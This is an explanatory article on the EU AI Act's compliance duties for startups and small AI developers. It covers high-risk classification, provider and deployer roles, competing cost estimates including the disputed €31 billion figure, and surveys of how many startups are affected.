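# EU AI Act compliance burdens on startups and small AI developers

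## What the AI Act requires of a small developer

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run until 2028. It covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and companies in the EU that use such systems in their work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the heaviest duties before they began and simplified some rules. The amended Act has been law since 27 July 2026.

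A firm's duties depend on what its AI system is for and whether the firm makes the system or only uses it, and much less on the firm's size. A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants has the same duties as a multinational with a rival product, though the smaller company gets some relief in how it may carry them out. The case for this is that a discriminatory hiring tool does the same harm to an applicant whoever built it. The case against is that a large firm can spread the cost of a compliance department over many products, and a startup usually can't.

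### Four tiers of risk

The AI Act's strictest rules prohibit anyone from selling or using AI for certain practices. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, which has applied only since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. This ban applies to apps built for that purpose, but also to an ordinary image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images, if its maker has no reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

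The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting a long set of requirements. Most of the debate about startups concerns this tier.

The transparency duties sit below the high-risk tier. Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones.

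All other systems carry no specific duties. The European Commission's FAQ repeats an estimate from the time of the 2021 proposal that 85% of AI systems fall in this bottom tier. The forecast predates ChatGPT and gives a share of systems, not of firms. Regardless of tier, every company that makes or professionally uses AI must take measures to support "AI literacy" among its staff, but since the Omnibus it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

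### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the official rules for classifying an AI system as high-risk. Under the first rule, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. The relevant law must also require a third-party check before sale.

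The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a feature that reduces a factory's energy use is probably outside the definition if its failure only wastes energy, while one that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown is inside it. Machinery is now largely outside the Act, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

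A software startup is more likely to fall under the second route, Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. Under this route, a system must match a specific use on the list to be high-risk, so a police force's shift-scheduling software does not qualify merely because the police use it.

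Even a listed use can escape, under Article 6(3), if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
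- does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work or their economic situation. Much of what hiring and lending startups sell fits this definition.

A firm that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. According to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the Council refused and settled for a simpler form.

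How much room the exception leaves in practice depends partly on guidance from the European Commission. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline for the guidelines. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect. According to a summary of the draft on the legal news site Mondaq, putting a human in the loop does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

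### Provider or deployer

The provider carries most of the burden. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their professional activity. Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the competence and authority for it.

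A ten-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider, and the employers who buy the software are deployers. The Commission's overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The firm almost certainly cannot use the Article 6(3) exception, because scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling. It must therefore meet the full set of duties.

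When a web shop adds a chatbot built on another company's model, the company that trained the model remains the model's provider. The shop's role depends on how it got the chatbot. If it rents a finished product under the vendor's name, it is a deployer, and the vendor must build in the notice that the chatbot is a machine. If the shop's own developers connect the model and run the result under the shop's name, the shop becomes the provider of an AI system. Its duties are still modest. It must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, where this isn't obvious, and ensure that generated content carries the machine-readable mark. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, only thirteen days before the duties began to apply.

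The third firm buys a general tool for classifying text, retrains it on past hiring decisions and uses it to screen applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Although the firm bought the tool, it therefore has the same duties as the company that built its ranking software from scratch. A firm also becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

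The original vendor then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and attached fines to them. The vendor can avoid them by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious vendor will presumably put that in its terms. A separate rule requires anyone who supplies an AI system, model or component for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and access the provider needs. It is not obvious from the text how the two rules fit together when a vendor has ruled out high-risk use, and a small buyer has little leverage to settle the question by negotiation.

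### What the provider of a high-risk system has to do

In rough order of work, the firm with the ranking software must:

1. Run a risk management process over the whole life of the system: identify what could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, test, and repeat.
2. Govern its data. Training, validation and test data have to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the firm has to look for biases and correct them. Where strictly necessary, it may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose.
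3. Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years.
4. Build in automatic logging, so that someone can later trace what the system did.
5. Supply instructions that explain to deployers what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it fails.
6. Design the system so that a person can monitor it, override it and stop it.
7. Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
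8. Set up a quality management system (QMS), meaning documented procedures that keep design, testing, records and corrections in compliance, including who in the firm answers for what.
9. Put the system through a conformity assessment, the check before sale that it meets the requirements, then sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark.
10. Register the system in the EU database.
11. Monitor the system after sale under a written plan, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities.

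The first seven items concern the product, and a careful developer would do part of that work even if no law required it. The QMS concerns the company, so a ten-person company that coordinates over chat has to write down procedures it has never needed before.

A startup that retrains its model every few weeks may have to repeat this work, because a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, however, changes that the provider planned in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

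### Who carries out the conformity assessment

For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process against the Act, and no outside body reviews the product before it is sold. The ranking software falls in this group.

Biometric systems are the only Annex III category that can involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance, or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

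AI in Annex I products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the Act's requirements. For a medical device, this often means using a notified body, which the manufacturer would have needed anyway. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

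### Small firms and general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build on. Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that many operations, so a well-funded startup can reach the threshold. The startup then has to document the model, give information about it to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to fall under much stricter safety duties.

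Adapting someone else's model rarely triggers these obligations. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats the modifier as a new model provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text, so fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 7,000 times less than the lowest threshold.

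A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights does not have to prepare documentation for authorities or for firms that build on the model, unless the model is among the most powerful. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. This exemption does not apply to sellers of finished high-risk systems, who must meet all the duties for those systems even if they publish their code in full.

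### Sizes and dates

The Act's relief for small firms depends on two definitions. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Within that group, a microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million on either measure, so the ten-person firm has one employee too many to qualify as one. Staff of controlling companies count too, so a startup owned by a large group does not qualify as an SME. The Omnibus added a category for small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

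| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models (older models have until 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including marking by new generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems already on the market; the ninth prohibition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
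| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

In December 2026, the shop with the chatbot already has duties to meet, while the firm with the ranking software has little to do under the Act beyond AI literacy. The European Union postponed only the sections on classification, requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment, registration and monitoring were not postponed, but they concern systems that Article 6 makes high-risk, and Article 6 does not apply yet.

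A firm that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This exemption suits a manufacturer that sells the same device for years, but a startup that rebuilds its software every few months may soon lose it.

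## What it costs to bring one high-risk system to market

No company has yet had to bring a high-risk system into compliance with the AI Act, so every cost figure is a forecast. Most figures in public debate go back to one study, which the European Commission ordered while drafting the law. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote it with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone and finished in April 2021. They estimated the cost of the requirements in the Commission's 2020 White Paper because the Act's text was not yet final.

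### Hours times wages

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They split each requirement into small tasks, such as checking data or holding a meeting, and took a standard time for each task from tables that the German government uses. They multiplied the hours by €32, the EU's average hourly wage in information and communication, then added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

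| Requirement | Cost in the study | Does the Commission count it for providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, the user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, firms do this anyway |
| Total | €29,277 | About €10,000 |

The total is about €29,000, or 17% of €170,000, which is the source of the claim that the Act adds 17% to the cost of AI. Desk work accounts for only about €11,000, or 343 hours. Most of the rest pays for a fifth of a full-time post (€12,800) and security testing (€5,000).

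A cost estimate should leave out what a firm would spend without the law. Renda and colleagues assumed that IT companies already do half of the required work, and that other sectors do less, depending on how heavily they rely on data, but would catch up as they gained experience. These assumptions cut the average cost for 2025 by about 36%, to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost.

The 50% cut is a guess, and the 2025 figure assumes the law was enacted in 2022. For 2022, the study's totals imply a cut of only about 10%. A manufacturer that first meets the duties in 2028 looks more like the 2022 case, but a software startup would get the full 50% cut from the start, leaving a cost of about €14,600.

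Industry experts told the study team that €32 an hour was too low for people who build AI. The team replied that these experts worked in richer economies and that an EU average was a reasonable reference point. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the objection and added that compliance staff are expensive too. Doubling the wage would raise the total from €29,277 to about €53,000.

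The method also makes compliance cost proportional to the development budget, so a system that costs half as much to build costs half as much to bring into compliance. This is convenient for estimating an EU-wide total but less convincing for a single startup, where someone has to read the rules however cheap the system was to build.

### The Commission's lower figure

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed law, uses the same five numbers and arrives at €6,000–7,000 per system. The Commission excluded the costs of robustness and accuracy, reasoning that a product has to work anyway, and of human oversight, reasoning that the deployer's staff do that work. That left about €10,000, which it called a theoretical maximum. It then subtracted another third for work that companies would do without the law.

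The Commission's adjustments are partly fair. The employer who buys the ranking software will pay for the person who oversees it, although the provider still has to design the software so that someone can. The final discount looks generous because the study's 36% was an average over all five requirements, and the Commission applied roughly the same discount after removing the requirement that firms are most likely to meet without a law.

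The Commission compared this cost with the average annual value added of small firms, which it put at €174,000 for an SME and €69,000 for a microenterprise. The cost for one system would equal about 4% of the SME's annual value added and about 10% of the microenterprise's. The Commission concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", but acknowledged that the costs might discourage some SMEs at the margin, depending on the market.

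A bigger problem is that the Commission gave no quality management system (QMS) cost for high-risk systems whose providers assess themselves, although the Act requires those providers to have a QMS too. The ten-person firm with the ranking software is in this group, and it is the kind of company that would have to build one from nothing. The Commission assumed that companies whose products go to a notified body, and those selling remote biometric identification, already have a QMS. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already have such systems and that counting the cost would be "misleading". In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers later called the QMS "one of the most costly obligations" (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 146* page).

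### Adding a quality management system

Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without a quality management system (QMS) would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. These figures come largely from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a 100-person company launching one medical device. When the team showed his estimates to a workshop, six of eleven respondents considered them the most realistic.

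Besides the quality management system, the upfront sum includes €62,550 for setting up and auditing an information security system, which the authors expected to become best practice, and €13,000–37,500 for documenting the first product and having a notified body review it. Of the yearly €71,400, €62,400 pays for one full-time compliance employee and the rest for an annual audit.

To scale this down to smaller firms, the authors treated the yearly costs as fixed and split most of the others in half, with one half fixed and the other proportional to staff:

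year-one cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

A firm without a quality management system (QMS) faces a fixed cost of €167,100–235,625 and a variable cost of €97,300–165,825. The variable cost is multiplied by 0.1 for a firm with ten staff, so the low estimate for the total is about €177,000 (€167,100 + €97,300 × 0.1).

The formula assumes that a notified body audits the firm, but most Annex III providers assess themselves. The last column below therefore excludes the cost of external audits and the notified body's review. That column, the ten-person row and the costs per employee are new calculations from the study's figures.

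| Staff | Year one, with notified body | Per employee | Year one, self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 | €130,000–185,000 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 | €156,000–231,000 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 | €187,000–287,000 |

The firm with the ranking software would spend roughly as much on its first year of compliance as the study's reference system costs to build. Work on the five requirements would cost up to €29,277 more, though the two estimates overlap somewhat because both include documentation.

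The estimate for very small firms depends heavily on the assumption of a full-time compliance post, which accounts for a third to a half of the self-assessment cost at ten staff. A ten-person company with one product seems very unlikely to give a tenth of its workforce to compliance. If a quarter of a post were enough, the range would fall to about €84,000–139,000, still more than ten times the Commission's figure.

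### Who can carry a fixed cost

In the table, cost per employee is more than six times higher for a firm with ten staff than for one with 100. Part of that gap comes from assuming, without data, that half of most items is fixed. But even if every cost except the compliance post shrank in proportion to staff, the ten-person firm would still pay two to three times as much per employee.

Large incumbents can spread the cost of a QMS over many products, and they probably have one already, which is the basis for the argument that the Act favours them. Renda and colleagues put first-year costs at €159,000–202,000 for a 50-person firm that only needs to upgrade its QMS, against €216,000–319,000 for one that starts from nothing. The advantage is probably larger, because the lower range includes €62,400 for the compliance post, a cost they write that a firm with a QMS would have anyway. Without it,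 the range is about €97,000–140,000.

The paper acknowledges that the upfront cost might be too high for SMEs and could act as an entry barrier. Some of the companies interviewed said they might stay out of regulated AI altogether. The paper responds that the expense comes mostly once, because after a firm has its QMS, the next product needs only its own documentation and product work. For a ten-person firm that self-assesses, the formula puts the extra documentation at about €5,500–16,500. This is a good answer for a company with a second product, but many startups have only one and may run out of money before they get to another.

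The European Commission argued that large firms gain little from their size, because most compliance costs recur with every new application. This is plausible for the costs the Commission counted, such as testing a new set of training data, but not for the cost of a quality management system (QMS).

The Commission also accepted that some products would stop being worth selling. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider doesn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. In such a case, the Commission wrote, the law puts non-discrimination ahead of the lost business. But a fixed compliance cost can also make a fair product unprofitable if too few customers buy it.

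### What the estimates leave out

Renda and colleagues excluded the cost of outside lawyers and consultants because it varies so much between firms. The legal fees they found ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so 40 hours of advice would cost between €10,000 and €64,000. Stakeholders generally agreed that these fees would hit SMEs hardest, since they rarely have a lawyer on staff.

The study also doesn't estimate the cost of delay. A company that needs a certificate can't sell its product while it waits, which the study describes as a major opportunity cost. A firm that assesses itself doesn't have to wait for a notified body, but its developers still spend time on documentation that they would otherwise spend on the product.

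A third gap in all the estimates above is the time a small firm spends chasing a supplier for documents. The authors noted that developers who build on open-source components or pre-trained systems might struggle to document the training data. This gap has probably grown since 2021, as many startups now build on models that someone else trained. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, describes difficulties in getting compliance information for high-risk systems, particularly when they use open-source models.

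### The €31 billion dispute

The most widely quoted figures came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

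In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that the Center had taken these numbers from a CEPS study and misused them. It argued that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment in the EU, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored business-as-usual costs.

The study's figures support CEPS. Its projection of €31.3 billion in costs for 2021 to 2025 uses the higher of two market forecasts and assumes that the law covers every AI system and that no firm already does any of the work. If the law covers 10% of systems, as the study assumed, and firms already do some of the work, the total falls to €1.0–2.4 billion. Conformity assessments raise the upper figure to €4.4 billion, so the Center's headline figure was about seven times too high on the study's own assumptions.

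When the Commission raised the same objection, Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% figure was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. The Commission and CEPS answered that the law covers only particular uses within those sectors. Mueller's headline figure would be too high even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk. The total would then be about €11 billion, assuming AI spending is spread evenly across the economy.

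He had a better reply to the business-as-usual assumption, asking why the law is needed if companies already do what it demands. The Commission said that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". That is a reasonable case for having a law, but it fits poorly with a cost estimate that relies on most firms already meeting the law's demands.

The €400,000 estimate is too high for the size of firm it was applied to. According to Tech Monitor, the Center used it for a small business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. CEPS guessed that Mueller had added €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (QMS) to €71,400 for maintaining it, but those costs are for a firm of 100 people. For a firm of 50, the study gives a total of at most €319,000 with a notified body, or about €231,000 if the firm assesses itself. With the Center's implied profit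 of €1 million, those maximums equal 32% and 23% of profit, compared with the Center's 40%. Voss later added to the error by writing that a QMS costs "at least" €400,000.

The Center was nonetheless right to count the cost of the QMS. The Commission called a firm that has to build one from scratch a "truly exceptional case", arguing that most of the companies concerned already sell products under safety laws. That may be true of medical device makers, but it is doubtful for companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software. Mueller suggested that the Commission offer to reimburse these costs if it really believed firms would not bear them. The Commission pointed to its support programmes instead. CEPS agreed that the costs were "relevant", especially for SMEs.

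### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer totals are little help in estimating the cost of one system. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That equals the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, of which the EU's share was €726 million. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to treat DIGITALEUROPE's figure with caution.

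The European Commission projects that its Omnibus package will save up to €5 billion by 2029. That estimate covers changes to data, AI and cybersecurity law together, so it can't be used to work out the cost of AI compliance alone. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* nevertheless cites it as a sign of how heavy the burden on startups and SMEs is.

Notified bodies have begun to publish actual prices. The certification company BSI (2025) lists a rate of €545 an hour for AI Act work, while the 2021 study assumed €300 for audits and €400 for reviewing documents. At BSI's rate, the study's review of a single product would cost about €4,100–10,200 instead of €3,000–7,500. Reissuing a certificate after a change in its scope costs at least €1,088. These fees apply to makers of medical devices and some biometric systems, but not to the firm with the ranking software.

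## How many startups are affected and what they expect

Only providers of high-risk systems face the costs described above, so the burden on startups as a group depends on how many of them make one. The European Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that no more than 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Ben Mueller, who produced the €31 billion estimate, said in ITIF's account that the whole cost debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

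### What the 5–15% counts

The Commission had no data behind the range. EU lawmakers had not yet decided which uses to list as high-risk, and the Commission reasoned that a category meant for "exceptional circumstances" should be small. It used the range to scale down its estimate of compliance costs in 2025, from about €3 billion for every AI application in the EU to €100–500 million for the high-risk ones.

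The range is a share of all AI systems, including spam filters and sales forecasts. People who write about startups usually mean either the share of startups whose main product is high-risk or the share with at least one high-risk use among everything they sell. These shares can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the law. Suppose ten startups sell four AI tools each. Three of the startups have one high-risk tool each, and for one of those three it is the main product. Then 7.5% of the tools are high-risk, 10% of the startups have a high-risk main product, and 30% have at least one high-risk tool.

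Most of the evidence comes from appliedAI, a Munich group that promotes the use of AI in European business. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), Andreas Liebl and Till Klein of appliedAI asked founders about their main product. For *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI staff classified AI systems that companies use internally. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) sorts German startups by their riskiest use of AI.

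| What the figure counts | High-risk | Unclear | Who classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI applications (2021) | 5–15% | – | Nobody; the Commission assumed it |
| Main products of 113 startups (2022) | 33% | up to about 17% | The founders |
| 106 AI systems used in companies (2023) | 18% | 40% | appliedAI |
| 628 German startups, by riskiest use (2026) | 25% of those with a clear result | 11% of all | Language models and appliedAI's reviewers |

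### What founders said in 2022

Liebl and Klein ran their survey with national AI associations in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in October and November 2022. Besides the third of founders who called their main product high-risk, 45% called it general-purpose. The 45% figure is a poor guide to how many startups have general-purpose duties under today's law, because the questionnaire defined "general purpose" broadly enough to include tools for image recognition or translation, whereas the current duties apply to models above a threshold of training compute.

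About half of the startups (51%) expected the Act to slow their development work, and around 16% expected it to help their business. Liebl and Klein give two figures for those considering leaving the EU or giving up AI: 16% in the summary and about 12% in the main text. The question allowed several answers, and its stated base is 142, although there were only 113 startups. Both figures may describe the same people, since eighteen answers would be about 13% of 142 and 16% of 113. Someone may also have mistakenly copied the 16% who expected the Act to help their business into the summary. The "neutral impact" option was oddly worded, because founders who chose it were agreeing that the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits.

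Sixty-three founders estimated what compliance would cost them. Half gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000, and about a fifth expected to pay more. One four-person French startup wrote that the cost was "not estimable". The questionnaire had just shown the founders figures from the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues, which cover almost exactly the same range, so a founder with no idea of the cost could have picked a number from that range. The answers are therefore weak support for the study's figures.

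The founders' ranking of the requirements is probably more informative, because nobody had suggested an answer to them. They rated data governance and risk management the hardest, and considered record-keeping, human oversight and documentation doable. In the 2021 study, training data was the cheapest of the five requirements to meet.

The 33% figure warrants caution. Founders classified their own products, and Liebl and Klein did not check how well they understood the Act, although 65% had looked at it before. The Act was also still a draft, without the final version of the Article 6(3) exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk. The survey's publishers, which included associations of AI companies, had a stake in the result and used the survey to ask lawmakers for a narrower high-risk category.

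### When researchers do the classifying

For the 2023 study, appliedAI examined 106 published examples of AI in companies across ten departments, including marketing, purchasing and human resources. It classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42.

The 18% depends heavily on how appliedAI built the sample. It included 8 to 14 examples from each department, regardless of how much AI the department uses, and nine of the ten from human resources were high-risk. Excluding human resources, the share falls to 10 of 96, or about 10%, in the middle of the Commission's range. If every unclear case were high-risk, the share for the full sample would be 58%, but appliedAI reported that in its discussions with EU institutions, most of these cases looked more like low-risk ones.

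Some classifications depended on a single sentence in the draft. For example, appliedAI counted software that detects cyberattacks at an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's 2021 text, but noted that it would not be high-risk under the Council's November 2022 version, which excluded components used only for cybersecurity. By September 2024, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) had grown to 641 systems. The institute warns on the database's web page that the analysis dates from 2023 and does not account for the Article 6(3) exception.

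The 2026 study is much larger and applies the adopted text of the Act. The researchers used an AI search tool to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 startups. They assigned each use a risk tier by a vote of five language models, with ties going to the lower tier, and two human reviewers checked the results. Of the 559 startups with a clear result, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use, 147 had only transparency duties and 270 had neither. The models alone put 197 startups in the high-risk tier. The reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower tier and moved no startups up.

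The remaining 69 startups gave too little information to be classified. Depending on how many of them are high-risk, the high-risk share of all 628 is between 23% and 34%.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's assumption does not hold for German AI startups. But that assumption was about applications, and these startups have about four each. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is inside the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be around 25%. The published results count startups, not uses, so they don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

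Counting startups makes more sense than counting products for judging the burden, because a firm with one high-risk product out of four still needs a quality management system unless it drops that product.

The 25% figure is probably somewhat too high for the current law. The reviewers did not consider the Article 6(3) exception, because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply it. Hiring and credit startups will benefit less from this exception, because they usually profile people. The reviewers also expected the Digital Omnibus to leave the shares roughly unchanged, because they thought it only moved the deadlines. But the final law also narrowed the high-risk tier for industrial products, so some makers of industrial AI are presumably no longer in it.

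The sample is skewed. Startups apply to join the list or are nominated, mostly by venture capital firms and technology companies, and the list covers only Germany.

Startups with high-risk AI uses are concentrated in health care, transport and human resources. Firms that build on generative AI are less likely than the average startup to have a high-risk use. Of the 111 such firms in the study, 14 had one, while 66 had only transparency duties.

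### The cost of not knowing

A startup that can't tell whether its product is high-risk has to pay someone to find out, even if the answer turns out to be no, and a lawyer alone may not be enough. In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023), which classified AI systems under the draft law, only the computer scientists on the team recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the lawyer recognised others. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) likewise describes classification as work that takes legal, technical and industry knowledge. A ten-person firm rarely has staff who cover all three areas.

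Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on a design detail. According to the appliedAI Institute, shift-planning software may be low-risk if it works from predicted customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A startup that adds such a feature in an update may have to classify the product again.

A firm that is unsure whether its product is high-risk can comply as if it were, perhaps unnecessarily, or wait and risk having to rebuild the product under time pressure. In 2023 appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk category to be safe. If they do, the Act imposes costs on some firms it was not meant to cover, and estimates based on the true number of high-risk systems leave out those costs.

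The Commission anticipated this problem in 2021, when it considered a law with only general criteria, under which each provider would judge its own risk. It chose a fixed list of uses instead because firms would otherwise face "significant legal uncertainty" and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them. Article 6(3) brought back some of that self-assessment. Lawmakers meant it as relief, and it does help firms with clear cases, but firms with borderline cases now have to pay for legal advice on one more question.

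### What firms report in interviews

*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews that Jana Costas and her team conducted in September and October 2025 and a workshop they held with companies and civil society groups. The interviewees ranged from startups to SAP and BMW. Costas chose them for variety, and the German AI Association helped with contacts, so the study can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

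Most companies supported the Act's aims. Their complaints were about classification, duplicate paperwork and having no one to ask. Some said they limit or avoid high-risk AI, even where this means losing business, and others reported longer development times. At Tiplu, a medical software company that recently outgrew the small-firm category, a machine-learning developer has been helping the head of compliance with the Act part-time for about a year and a half.

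Customers add to the compliance work. Tiplu also sells a tool for writing medical letters, which is not a medical device. Hospitals still ask Tiplu in their tenders to promise that the product meets all legal requirements that may apply, "currently and in the future". A startup with a low-risk product may therefore have to spend time on the Act because its customers are nervous about compliance.

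Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment technology firm Empion, said in an interview that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that documentation had always been part of good engineering at her company. In the same interview, she said that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies with few resources. Empion started early and so had less left to do, which helps reconcile the two statements. In her experience, customers were hesitant, but Empion was still closing deals.

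Some of the burdens founders mention come from laws other than the AI Act. In 2022, a healthcare startup developing a system to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients told Liebl and Klein that it was considering leaving high-risk AI for creative software. Certification under the EU's existing medical device law would cost €300,000–400,000 and take about a year to begin. The AI Act would add a further cost that the founder couldn't estimate.

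DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* draws on interviews with nine startups and smaller firms in March and April 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. All nine were nominees for an award that the trade association runs. About two-thirds had only a basic knowledge of the proposal. Half expected to need 6–12 months to comply once the technical standards were final, and others expected to need longer. Firms that considered themselves low-risk often saw the Act as a selling point, while those that expected to be high-risk feared it would hold back their products. One firm had already had to revise its belief that it was low-risk.

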